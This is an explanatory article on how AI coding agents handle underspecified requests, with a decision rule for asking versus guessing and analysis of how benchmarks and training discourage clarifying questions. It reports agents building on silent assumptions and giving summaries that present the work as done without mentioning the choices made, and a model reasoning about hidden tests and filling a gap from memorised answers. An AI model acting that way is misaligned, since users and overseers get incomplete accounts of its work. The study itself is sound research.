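# Clarifying Questions and Unstated Assumptions in AI Coding Agents

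## What a coding agent can do when a request leaves something out

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to carry out a request. A programmer types a sentence or two, and the agent works until it has a result, sometimes after hundreds of commands.

A request of a sentence or two is usually underspecified, meaning it lacks information the agent needs to produce what the user wants. The agent can search the code for the missing information, ask the user what they want (a clarifying question), or pick an interpretation and build on it. Agents tend to pick an interpretation. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Ambig-SWE* that the models they tested did not consult the user about incomplete requests unless the prompt told them to.

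### How an agent works through a request

The language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its tools and instructions, carries out the actions the model calls for and, in a test, scores the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt, meaning all the text the model receives, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a message to the user or with a tool call, such as an instruction to list the files in a folder. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call. That message usually reports finished work, but Bolin notes that it may also be a question for the user.

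Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how an agent might respond to the request "fix the failing tests". It might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. A run is everything the agent does from receiving a request to handing in its result, including any exchange with the user.

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude Code stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. That judgement is easier for some problems than for others. A wrong file name makes the next command fail with an error message, but code based on a wrong guess about the user's intention may run without errors, so the agent gets no sign that it was missing a fact.

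The user's request is only a small part of the prompt. In Codex, the harness precedes it with general instructions for the particular model, a list of tools, rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and any instructions the user has saved for all sessions. Claude Code similarly reads a file named CLAUDE.md, or one named AGENTS.md, in which a team records its conventions. A line in such a file can supply a detail that the request leaves out ("we identify customers by tax number"), or it can discourage the agent from asking questions at all.

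### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory requirements

Wu and Fard (2024), in *HumanEvalComm*, took 164 small Python exercises and damaged their descriptions by hand, so that a programmer would need to ask something before writing correct code. One exercise is a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. To create missing information, they cut the description off:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
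    """Return list with elements incremented
    """
```

Nothing here tells the reader how much to add. To create a request with several readings, they made the wording vague instead:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by a number.
    >>> incr_list([1, 2, 3])
    [2, 3, 4]
    """
```

The sentence alone allows any number, but the example underneath points to 1. Wu and Fard found that vague wording often failed to create a real need for a question, because the examples or the function's name and inputs revealed the answer. Removing "descendingly" from an instruction to sort an array might change nothing, so they replaced it with "descendingly or ascendingly". An agent working in a large project has many more such clues.

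For contradictory requirements, they changed the example so that it no longer agreed with the sentence:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1.
    >>> incr_list([1, 2, 3])
    [3, 4, 5]
    """
```

The sentence calls for adding 1 and the example adds 2. Any program must go against one of them.

*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) defines the same categories with sets. Let R be the requirements in the request, H the set of all programs that satisfy R, and H\* the set of programs that do what the user intends.

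- A request is ambiguous if H\* is smaller than H (H\* ⊂ H). Some program meets every stated requirement, and the user would still reject it.
- A request is incomplete if there is a missing requirement r such that H\* contains exactly the programs that satisfy R and r together, and H\* is again smaller than H.
- A request is inconsistent if H is empty.

By these definitions, every incomplete request is also ambiguous, so the categories overlap. They are still useful because they call for different remedies. The user has to add a fact to an incomplete request and withdraw something from a contradictory one. The definitions also leave out differences that don't matter to the user. For example, two programs that differ only in variable names both belong to H\*, so an agent has no reason to ask which names the user prefers.

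Early research on questions in code generation used exercises of about this size. ClarifyGPT (2023) had a model write several programs for the same request, ran them on the same inputs, and asked the user a question if the outputs differed. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that outputs can also differ because one program has a bug, even when the request is clear. TiCoder (2024) showed users automatically generated tests and used the users' verdicts on them to choose among candidate programs. In the same year, Wu and Fard reported that models free to reply with either code or a question wrote code in more than 60% of their responses to the damaged descriptions. Those models are now several generations old, and they had no project files to consult.

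### Looking it up, asking or assuming

Suppose a user writes "stop the importer creating duplicate customers". The importer is a script that adds customers from a file to a database every night. Each customer has an email address and a tax number, and the user has not said which one identifies a customer.

The agent can look for the answer in the code. The database may already prevent two customers from having the same tax number, or a project instruction may give the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues distinguish the expected behaviour of the software, which often only the user knows, from the location of the files to change, which an agent can find in the code. An agent should not need to ask where the importer is. Code can be misleading about expected behaviour, though. If an older script matches customers by email, that may be the company's rule or the mistake the user is now complaining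 about.

The agent can ask, "Are two rows the same customer when the email matches, or when the tax number matches?" The user has to stop and answer, and the agent may have to wait. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much damage it would do.

A third option is to make an assumption and report it. The agent matches customers by email, finishes the work and tells the user about the choice. Fang and colleagues check whether such reports state what the request left open, what the agent implemented, and a plausible alternative. A report on the importer would meet that standard if it read "You did not specify how to identify a customer, so I matched by email; the alternative is to match by tax number." The user can then correct the choice in one sentence, but only after the work is done, and only if they read the report with some care.

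The agent can also make a silent assumption, adopting an interpretation and building on it without telling the user. For example, Wu and colleagues gave DeepSeek Coder a description that broke off mid-sentence, after "two distinct elements in the list that". The model returned a function that checks whether any number occurs twice, without mentioning the unfinished sentence. A version they had trained to ask questions replied that the description seemed incomplete and requested the rest.

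Agents also interrupt users to get permission. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes these requests from questions about the task. Claude may need approval to use a tool, for instance to delete files, or it may need to ask something about the task, such as which database to use in a new project. Both pause the run, but the agent learns more about what the user wants only when it asks about the task. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent seeks approval before each file edit and shell command. A user could approve twenty edits to the importer and never learn that the agent had to choose between email and tax number. Switching to a mode that allows edits without approval removes most of these interruptions, but the request is still missing the same information.

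### How a silent assumption disappears from view

Suppose the agent silently chooses email, and the user meant tax number. The new code looks like this:

```python
def import_row(row):
    customer = Customer.find(email=row["email"])
    if customer:
        customer.update(name=row["name"],
                        tax_number=row["tax_number"])
    else:
        Customer.create(**row)
```

This is tidy code, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the tax numbers has little reason to object. But it fails in two ways. A company that appears once with its sales email and once with its accounts email still becomes two customers, which may be what the user was complaining about. And unlike the old importer, the new one merges two companies that share a bookkeeper's email address, overwriting the first company's tax number with the second's.

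The agent then writes a test for its own change:

```python
def test_no_duplicate_customers():
    row = {"name": "Acme", "email": "info@acme.example",
           "tax_number": "111"}
    import_row(row)
    import_row(row)
    assert Customer.count() == 1
```

The test imports an identical row twice, so it passes whether the code matches customers by email or by tax number. A stricter test might import two rows with the same email and different tax numbers, but an agent that has settled on email would write that test to expect one customer. In both cases the agent bases the test on the same interpretation as the code, so a pass shows only that the code does what the agent took the request to mean. A user who sees the test pass may well assume that the code does what they meant.

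The agent ends with a summary: "The importer no longer creates duplicate customers. I added a test, and all tests pass." The agent uses the user's word "duplicate" in a sense the user did not intend. The user sees the request repeated back as done, and so has no obvious reason to open the file.

Further work makes the choice even harder to notice. If the user next requests one monthly invoice per customer, the agent will read the importer, find that it identifies customers by email, and build the invoices on that. The original guess is now part of the code, so even an agent that carefully looks up the answer will find the wrong one. One reason Fang and colleagues give for clarifying early is that an assumption becomes harder to correct as more development rests on it.

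They also provide some evidence on how much agents leave out of their reports. They had Claude Code make 40 small changes to six Python projects and explain each change briefly. A separate process, running the same model that had written the code, then reviewed the requests and the code changes without seeing the explanations. The agent's reports and the review together contained 262 decisions, of which 116 (44%) appeared only in the review. In separate runs without the review, the agent's final replies mentioned 70 decisions. Based on the percentages in the paper, 3 of the 70 came with a statement of what the request had left open, and 2 with all three pieces of information. These figures are rough because models did the reviewing and the counting, half of the tasks had complete requests, and the instruction to be brief left little room for alternatives. Still, most of the decisions the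 agent mentioned to the user were written as plain descriptions of the change, without any indication that the agent had made a choice.

One of their demonstrations resembles the importer. The agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. It reported that Brotli was now available where supported and that it had updated the documentation. Brotli support needed version 1.25 of another library, but Requests still accepted versions as old as 1.21.1, so a user with version 1.24 would not get the Brotli support described in the documentation. The request didn't specify whether to raise the minimum version, show a warning or accept the difference, and the agent didn't mention this choice in its report.

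### How a coding benchmark works

A coding benchmark is a set of automatically scored tasks. For each task, the agent receives a codebase and a description of what to change. After the agent submits its code, the benchmark runs tests that were hidden from the agent. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which the code passes these tests.

Unlike the tests an agent writes for itself, hidden tests come from someone who knew what the change should do. A hidden test for the importer could supply two rows with the same tax number and different email addresses, and the code above would fail. If nothing in the project pointed to tax numbers, even a skilled agent that guessed email would fail the same test. Benchmark builders see this as a defect in the task and try to remove it.

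*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task is a real bug report or feature request, and its hidden tests come from the change the project's developers accepted.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks, chosen after software developers reviewed 1,699 of the originals. The review flagged 38.3% of the task descriptions as underspecified. A description counted as underspecified if at least one of its three reviewers flagged it. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on this subset. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites tests that reject correct solutions and evidence that models had seen some of the answers in training.

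*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 longer tasks from 41 projects. People added a list of requirements to each task description and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. Deng and colleagues state that they measure how well models carry out a detailed request, and that resolving ambiguity is a separate ability. Because SWE-bench Verified discards tasks with serious gaps and SWE-Bench Pro fills in the gaps, an agent can do very well on both without handling a request like the one about the importer.

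## When a question is worth its cost: the theory

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to compare the downsides of asking the user with those of guessing wrong.

### The ask-or-guess rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's best reading of the request is right, R the cost of redoing the work after a wrong choice, and q the cost of a question. An agent that guesses pays nothing when it is right and R when it is wrong, which averages out to (1 − p)R. An agent that asks pays q every time and then builds what the user wants. Asking therefore beats guessing when

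(1 − p)R > q

Suppose the agent estimates a 70% chance that email is the right way to match customers. A wrong choice would take 60 minutes of the user's time, spent noticing the problem, explaining it and waiting for a new version. A question would take 5 minutes. Guessing would lose the user 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, which is more than 5, so the agent should ask. These figures, and all later ones about the importer, are illustrative.

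The agent's third option is to read the database schema, which defines the tables and their rules. Suppose this takes 1 minute and the agent finds a rule that makes it 96% sure of the answer.

| What the agent does | Cost up front | Expected cost of redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at once | 0 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 18 |
| Asks at once | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reads the schema, then guesses | 1 | 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 | 3.4 |
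| Reads the schema, then asks | 1 + 5 | 0 | 6 |

The agent should check the schema first, and after that a question is no longer worth 5 minutes. But the agent can't know in advance that the schema will help. If it finds nothing relevant, it has used a minute and still has to ask. With these numbers, checking first is better if the schema has more than about a 38% chance of settling the matter.

By the same rule, asking is also worthwhile whenever p is below 1 − q/R, which here is 1 − 5/60, or about 0.92. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore still ask.

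Over-asking means asking what the agent could find out itself, or what does not affect the result. The rule excludes the first kind of question because the agent has an easier way to get the answer, and the second because R is zero. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds test tasks by removing details from task descriptions. To help decide which details to remove, it ranks them by criticality × (1 − guessability), which has the same form as R × (1 − p).

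### Several gaps in one request

The importer request also leaves the agent to decide what to do with duplicates already in the database, which name to keep when two rows disagree, and whether to accept a row with no tax number. If the agent makes four independent choices and each is right with probability 0.7, all four are right with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Even at 0.95 per choice, all four are right only about 81% of the time.

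At 0.95, each guess loses 3 minutes on average and a question takes 5, so an agent that considers the choices one at a time will never ask. But together the four guesses lose 12 minutes on average, so asking saves time if the user can answer all four questions in one 8-minute sitting.

The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, but in practice they often aren't. An agent that has misunderstood what the company means by "customer" may get all four wrong for that reason, and a single answer could then correct all four.

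### When a wrong guess costs more or less

Some actions cannot be undone. The importer in the earlier example overwrote one company's tax number with another's. If nobody kept a backup and recovering the numbers takes 40 hours of work, R is 2,400 minutes and the agent should ask unless it is about 99.8% sure.

At the other extreme, the user may be content with several results. If every customer in a database has one email address and one tax number, a user who only wants the duplicates gone will accept matching on either. The agent has no reason to ask, even if it is completely unsure which one the user would pick.

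Showing the user a draft can also reduce the time lost to wrong guesses. Suppose the agent shows its change before the importer runs, and rejecting it and getting a new version takes only 8 minutes. Guessing then loses 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 minutes on average, which is less than a question would take. But the user has to notice the mistake. If they miss it half the time, and a missed mistake loses the full 60 minutes later, the average loss rises to 10.2 minutes, and asking takes less time again. An unstated assumption therefore loses more time on average than the same assumption stated at the top of the agent's report, where the user is more likely to notice it.

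R can also change during a run. Before the first nightly import, switching from email to tax number might take a small edit. Afterwards, someone also has to separate the merged customers. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models this as growing commitment, in which an answer loses value as more of the agent's actions depend on the missing fact.

### Where the rule comes from

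In the importer example, (1 − p)R is the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves when the agent knows the missing fact before acting. Ronald Howard developed this idea in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. His example is a company that must bid for a contract without knowing the lowest competing bid. If a clairvoyant offered to reveal that bid, the company should pay at most the difference between its expected profit with and without the information. Information that could not change the company's bid would be worth nothing.

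Researchers later applied the same reasoning to software that interrupts people. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) discusses interfaces in which either the user or the software can take the next step. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

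Horvitz derives two thresholds for this choice, based on the probability that the user wants an appointment. Filling one in is the best outcome if they do and the worst if they don't. Asking typically falls in between, since it slightly delays a user who wants the appointment and slightly annoys one who doesn't. So the program should do nothing when the probability is low, ask when it is middling and act when it is high. The thresholds vary with circumstances. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the program needs to be surer before acting.

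LookOut also avoided some questions by doing only part of the task. When it could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. A coding agent could similarly list the suspected duplicates without merging any, although a user who asked for a working importer would still not have one.

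### Versions for language models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the rule into a procedure that a language model can follow. The model lists the things the user might want and gives each a probability. For each candidate question, it imagines the possible answers, estimates how likely they are, and revises its probabilities as if it had received each one. The value of a question is

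VoI = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now)

where V is the expected result of the best available action. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, and acts once no question is worth its cost. In the importer example, V(now) is −18 minutes and V after either answer is 0, so the question is worth 18 minutes before its cost of 5.

They compared this procedure with simpler policies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness from real patient conversations, choosing flights and shopping online. The procedure matched or beat the best version of the simpler policies in 18 of 20 conditions. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking about an illness for several rounds after a confidence-based agent had stopped, because the reward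 for a correct diagnosis was ten times the reward for a correct animal guess.

However, in a test of five question costs on the guessing games, the procedure won at the three lowest and lost at the two highest. At the highest cost, it scored −0.96 while asking nothing scored 0, so its questions were not worth their cost. This was a hard comparison because Dong and colleagues picked the best competing policy separately for each cost. The experiments also included no coding tasks, and the agents chose from questions and actions supplied in advance, whereas a coding agent has to come up with its own.

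*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) covers how to choose which question to ask. The model writes several candidate programs that satisfy the request, proposes questions, and checks how each question would divide the candidates. If all candidates are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half. With eight candidate importers, a question that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while one that splits them seven and one yields about 0.54 bits. The paper reports that this method resolved ambiguity more effectively than having the model reason only about the questions. That fits a claim in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) that models tend to ask generic, safe questions unless they are rewarded for reducing uncertainty.

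The agent needs to consider the consequences of a wrong choice as well as how the candidates differ. Half of the eight importers might write their log to a file and half to the screen. Asking about the log would then yield a full bit of information, but the user might not care where the log goes.

Averages can be a poor guide when errors are irreversible, because one disaster may outweigh any number of good results. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of situations and can ask a mentor what to do in each. Its goal is to get through the whole series without a catastrophe, so its chance of success is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

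Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, an agent that does not keep asking at a steady rate can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. They then give an algorithm that asks in unfamiliar situations. Over time, it becomes nearly as safe as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. This guarantee assumes that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and that advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also perform well.

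These theorems assume a very long series and a mentor who always answers, so they are little help in deciding how often to ask during one afternoon's work on an importer. They do show why it helps to save the user's answers where the next run will find them, such as in the project's instruction file.

### What the rule takes for granted

An agent can only apply the rule to a gap it has noticed. If it never considers tax numbers, it gives its own reading a probability of 1. The wording of a request can make a gap harder to notice. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to see.

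The agent's probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. If it assigns email a 95% probability when the true figure is 70%, it will go ahead and guess, expecting to lose 3 minutes on average when the true expected loss is 18. Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably calibrated when guessing animals and less so when diagnosing illnesses. Disagreement among several candidate programs is an unreliable substitute for a probability because bugs can also cause it.

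The user may not know the answer. The person who asked for the fix may never have seen the database, or may confidently give a wrong answer. If the user can answer with probability k and otherwise leaves the agent to guess, the value of the question falls to k(1 − p)R. In the importer example, the question isn't worth asking when k is below about 28%.

Finally, q includes more than the time it takes to type a reply. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: the interruption itself, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust when questions become excessive. Gulati and colleagues cite Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), who showed that an interruption's effect on a person's work depends on its timing, and Mark and colleagues (2008), who measured the burden of recovering from badly timed interruptions. If answering the question about the importer takes 5 minutes and getting back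 into other work takes another 15, q is 20 and the agent should guess.

Waiting for an answer can be an even bigger drawback. An agent that asks a question just as the user starts a two-hour meeting may sit idle until the meeting ends, unless it can work on other parts of the task. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same penalty, which they describe as a simplification. A tenth question may annoy the user far more than the first.

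### The case for working without questions

People often hand work to an agent so that they can do something else. An agent that stops at midnight to ask about email addresses may have produced nothing by morning, when guessing would have given the user at least a draft. Every request also leaves many details open, most of which the user is happy to delegate. Pu and colleagues call a gap benign when agents fill it correctly in every trial. Asking about benign gaps wastes the user's time, but an agent cannot always tell them apart from the important ones. If only one in five of its questions concerns a choice like the one between email and tax number, the user spends 25 minutes answering five questions to avoid an expected loss of 18 minutes.

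Better models strengthen this argument. They guess better from the code, which raises p, and redo work faster, which lowers R, but a question still takes as much of the user's attention. If a wrong choice about the importer wasted 15 minutes instead of 60, guessing at 70% confidence would waste 4.5 minutes on average, and the agent should guess rather than ask. An agent could also build both versions and let the user choose, which may work better than a question because people sometimes don't know what they want until they see a result.

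This is a strong case, but faster models reduce only part of R. The user still has to discover that something is wrong, and speed does not restore an overwritten tax number. A model trained on the preferences of people in general may also do badly for someone whose wishes differ from the average, as Kobalczyk and colleagues note. Working without questions therefore makes most sense when the user will see the result, with its assumptions stated, before it takes effect, and much less sense for a script that changes customer records every night with nobody watching.

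## Why scoring and training favour finishing without asking

By the ask-or-guess rule, an agent should ask about some gaps, yet the models that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested did not ask unless the prompt told them to. A common explanation is that models learn from tests in which a question earns nothing. The argument has five premises, and some have much better support than others:

1. When nobody answers and only the final code counts, guessing scores better than asking. This is arithmetic.
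2. The best-known coding benchmarks score agents this way, and their builders try to remove the gaps that would call for a question. The builders' own accounts confirm this.
3. Developers train coding agents in similar environments, with hidden tests and no user. This is an inference about most commercial models.
4. Training in such an environment makes questions rarer. This follows from how the training works, provided that the model sometimes asks to begin with.
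5. The model keeps the habit when a user is there to answer. This is also an inference.

### What a question scores

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for code that passes the hidden tests and 0 for anything else, and nobody answers questions. An agent stops before changing any code to ask whether to match customers by email or tax number. If the harness ends the run there, it tests the original code, which fails, and the agent scores 0. If the harness sends back a stock reply telling the agent to carry on, the agent has used up a step and learned nothing. An agent that guesses correctly with probability p scores p on average, so guessing is better even when p is 1%.

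The earlier theory gives the same result. If k is the probability that the user can answer, a question is worth k(1 − p)R. In this benchmark k is zero, so a question is worth nothing, and an agent that never asks is making the right choice for this test.

Guessing instead of asking can raise an agent's score enough to matter on a leaderboard. Suppose two equally skilled agents take a 500-task benchmark, and each is unsure about 50 tasks, with a 30% chance of guessing right on each. If one agent asks on those tasks and gets no credit, while the other guesses, the one that guesses solves about 15 more and scores 3 percentage points higher. For comparison, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by 6 points in six months.

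Now suppose the benchmark subtracts λ points for wrong code and still gives 0 for a question. A guess earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 3, an agent should guess only if it is more than 75% sure. The table includes the agent from the importer example, which is 70% sure that email is right.

| Penalty λ | Guess only if p is above | Average score for guessing at p = 0.7 |
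|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

In the importer example, the user was better off being asked a question whenever the agent was less than about 92% sure. A benchmark would need an 11-point penalty to produce the same threshold.

However, a penalty only gives the agent a reason to stop. The benchmark also needs someone to answer questions, or asking them is not worthwhile. If an answer always leads to correct code and each question loses c points, asking scores 1 − c. With no penalty for wrong code, asking beats guessing when 1 − p > c, which is the ask-or-guess rule with R set to 1.

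### From factual answers to code

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to explain why models state falsehoods confidently. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. They prove that if a grader awards only 0 or 1, and always 0 for declining to answer, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

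Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, grade answers as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit for expressing uncertainty. They note that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to answers that "request clarification".

They propose telling the model, in the instructions, to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75, this formula gives a penalty of 3, though the paper prints 2. They want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt such penalties, because all the tests that reward guessing would outweigh a separate test for hallucination.

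The argument about scores applies directly to code. It holds even when the agent can search the project, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search doesn't settle the matter. But an underspecified request differs from a factual question in two ways. First, the right way to match customers depends on what this user wants, whereas a person's birthday is the same whoever asks. Kalai and colleagues exclude cases that depend on the user's intent from their definition of an error, such as an answer about mobile phones when the user asked about phones and meant landlines. Second, "I don't know" can be a complete response to a factual question, while a clarifying question is useful only if someone replies.

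The paper supports this part of the argument with the proof and the survey. It does not compare models trained under different grading rules, so it establishes that the incentive exists, but not how much of a model's behaviour comes from it.

### How SWE-bench Verified removed the need to ask

The original SWE-bench contained many tasks on which a developer might reasonably have asked a question. In one, a user of the Python library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting, and asks whether they have missed something. It is unclear from the report whether this behaviour is a bug or intended. The hidden test requires the function to display a warning that the setting is deprecated, in the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a later discussion. The agent cannot see that discussion and has nobody to ask.

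To find such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience, who rated each task's description and hidden tests from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe). OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer rated either one 2 or 3, or if it had another major flaw. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of tasks for hidden tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for underspecified descriptions. Many tasks had both problems, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% overall. It acknowledged that this filter probably removed some good tasks, but wanted to be confident that the remaining ones were solvable.

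Removing underspecified tasks made sense for measuring programming skill. OpenAI used a rubric to judge whether a description was underspecified "and hence unfair to be testing on", and it is unfair to fail an agent for not knowing something it had no way to learn. But OpenAI could also have made the test fair by adding someone to answer questions. Because it removed the tasks instead, an agent taking the benchmark rarely has a good reason to ask.

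Deng and colleagues added requirements to the task descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro, which removes the need for clarifying questions as effectively as leaving out ambiguous tasks. Yet they criticise earlier benchmarks for leaving those tasks out, since real developers have to deal with them.

Neither benchmark removed every gap. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that would have asked about it.

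### Where the two benchmarks stand

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

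In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

Some models passed tests of this kind anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task from the web framework Django requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter with that name at around that version, and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A developer who didn't know this would have had to ask. GPT-5.2 received full marks for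 filling the gap from its training data, but that method would not help with a private company's importer.

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI withdrew its endorsement because tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

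OpenAI therefore no longer supports either benchmark, but its reasons are unrelated to the lack of a user to ask. A successor with clearer descriptions and fairer tests would fix the flaws these audits found but still give agents no credit for asking questions. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish the hidden requirements its tests assume, which would at least show where an agent had to guess.

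### How training could pass the incentive to the model

A benchmark score could affect a model indirectly, if a developer compares several versions and releases the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning has a more direct effect. A model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose a developer uses the importer request as a training task, with hidden tests that expect the agent to match customers by tax number. The environment contains no user. Training might then go as follows:

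1. The model attempts the task eight times. Five attempts match by email, two match by tax number, and one stops to ask which to use.
2. The harness runs the hidden tests. The two tax-number attempts score 1 and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25.
3. In one common method, the training program compares each attempt with that average. The tax-number attempts are 0.75 above it, and the rest, including the question, are 0.25 below.
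4. The program adjusts the model so that text like the tax-number attempts becomes more likely and text like the others becomes less likely.
5. The process repeats over thousands of tasks. Matching by email will be right on some of them, but a question scores 0 on all of them, so it can never beat the average.

If the environment had included a user who answered, the agent could have matched by tax number and scored 1 in the attempt where it asked. Training would then have made the agent more likely to ask, without any special reward for asking.

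Training without a user can discourage questions only if the model sometimes asks them. If it never does, the training merely fails to teach it to ask. And if the developer has filtered out incomplete tasks, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, the training discourages questions only about complete requests. That is good in itself, and does harm only if the model also stops asking when something important is missing.

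Whether this describes the training of today's commercial agents depends on what their training environments contain. Trinh and colleagues state that current training rewards task completion and human preference, and that neither penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, but they cite no developer's description of its environments to support this claim. They also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a simulated human who answered its questions, so such an environment is feasible. The most direct evidence would be a developer's technical report that specifies whether anyone answers the model's questions during training. An agent's failure to ask is much weaker evidence, because it could have other causes.

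Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed behaviour that looks like a habit from training. Qwen 3 Coder, which needed stronger prompting than other models before it would interact, sometimes obtained the location of the relevant files from the user and then searched the code for them anyway. They describe the model as seemingly following a set procedure for SWE-bench-style tasks. It solved 52% of tasks when it had obtained file locations and 55% when it had not, whereas the other five models did better with them. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, because the model determined when to ask for locations. The study also did not examine how Qwen 3 Coder was trained.

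### Preference data as a second route

Developers also train models on preferences. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the winner more likely. A clarifying question can easily lose this comparison because the rater sees it next to a finished answer and never sees the better answer it might have led to.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied how this training affects the ways speakers check that they understand each other. They counted clarifying questions ("do you mean...?"), follow-up questions seeking more detail, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher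 or persuader, the researchers had a model write the next message from the conversation so far. After checking GPT-4's labels against their own, they used it to label the human and model messages.

On average, GPT-3.5 used these acts 77.5% less often than people did. In the English lessons, 3.8% of the teachers' messages were clarifying questions, compared with 0.6% of the model's. In the other two collections, none of the model's messages were clarifying questions.

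To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate example conversations. They then trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences judged by a language model. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and measured how well each version's use of the three acts matched that of the human speakers, after correcting for chance. Imitation training had no detectable effect. During preference training, the match got worse for all three acts, and the correlation between the amount of training and the match for clarifying questions was −0.78.

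The preference data may explain this, since questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on preferences from real people. After preference training, those models also used the three acts less often and matched human speakers less well.

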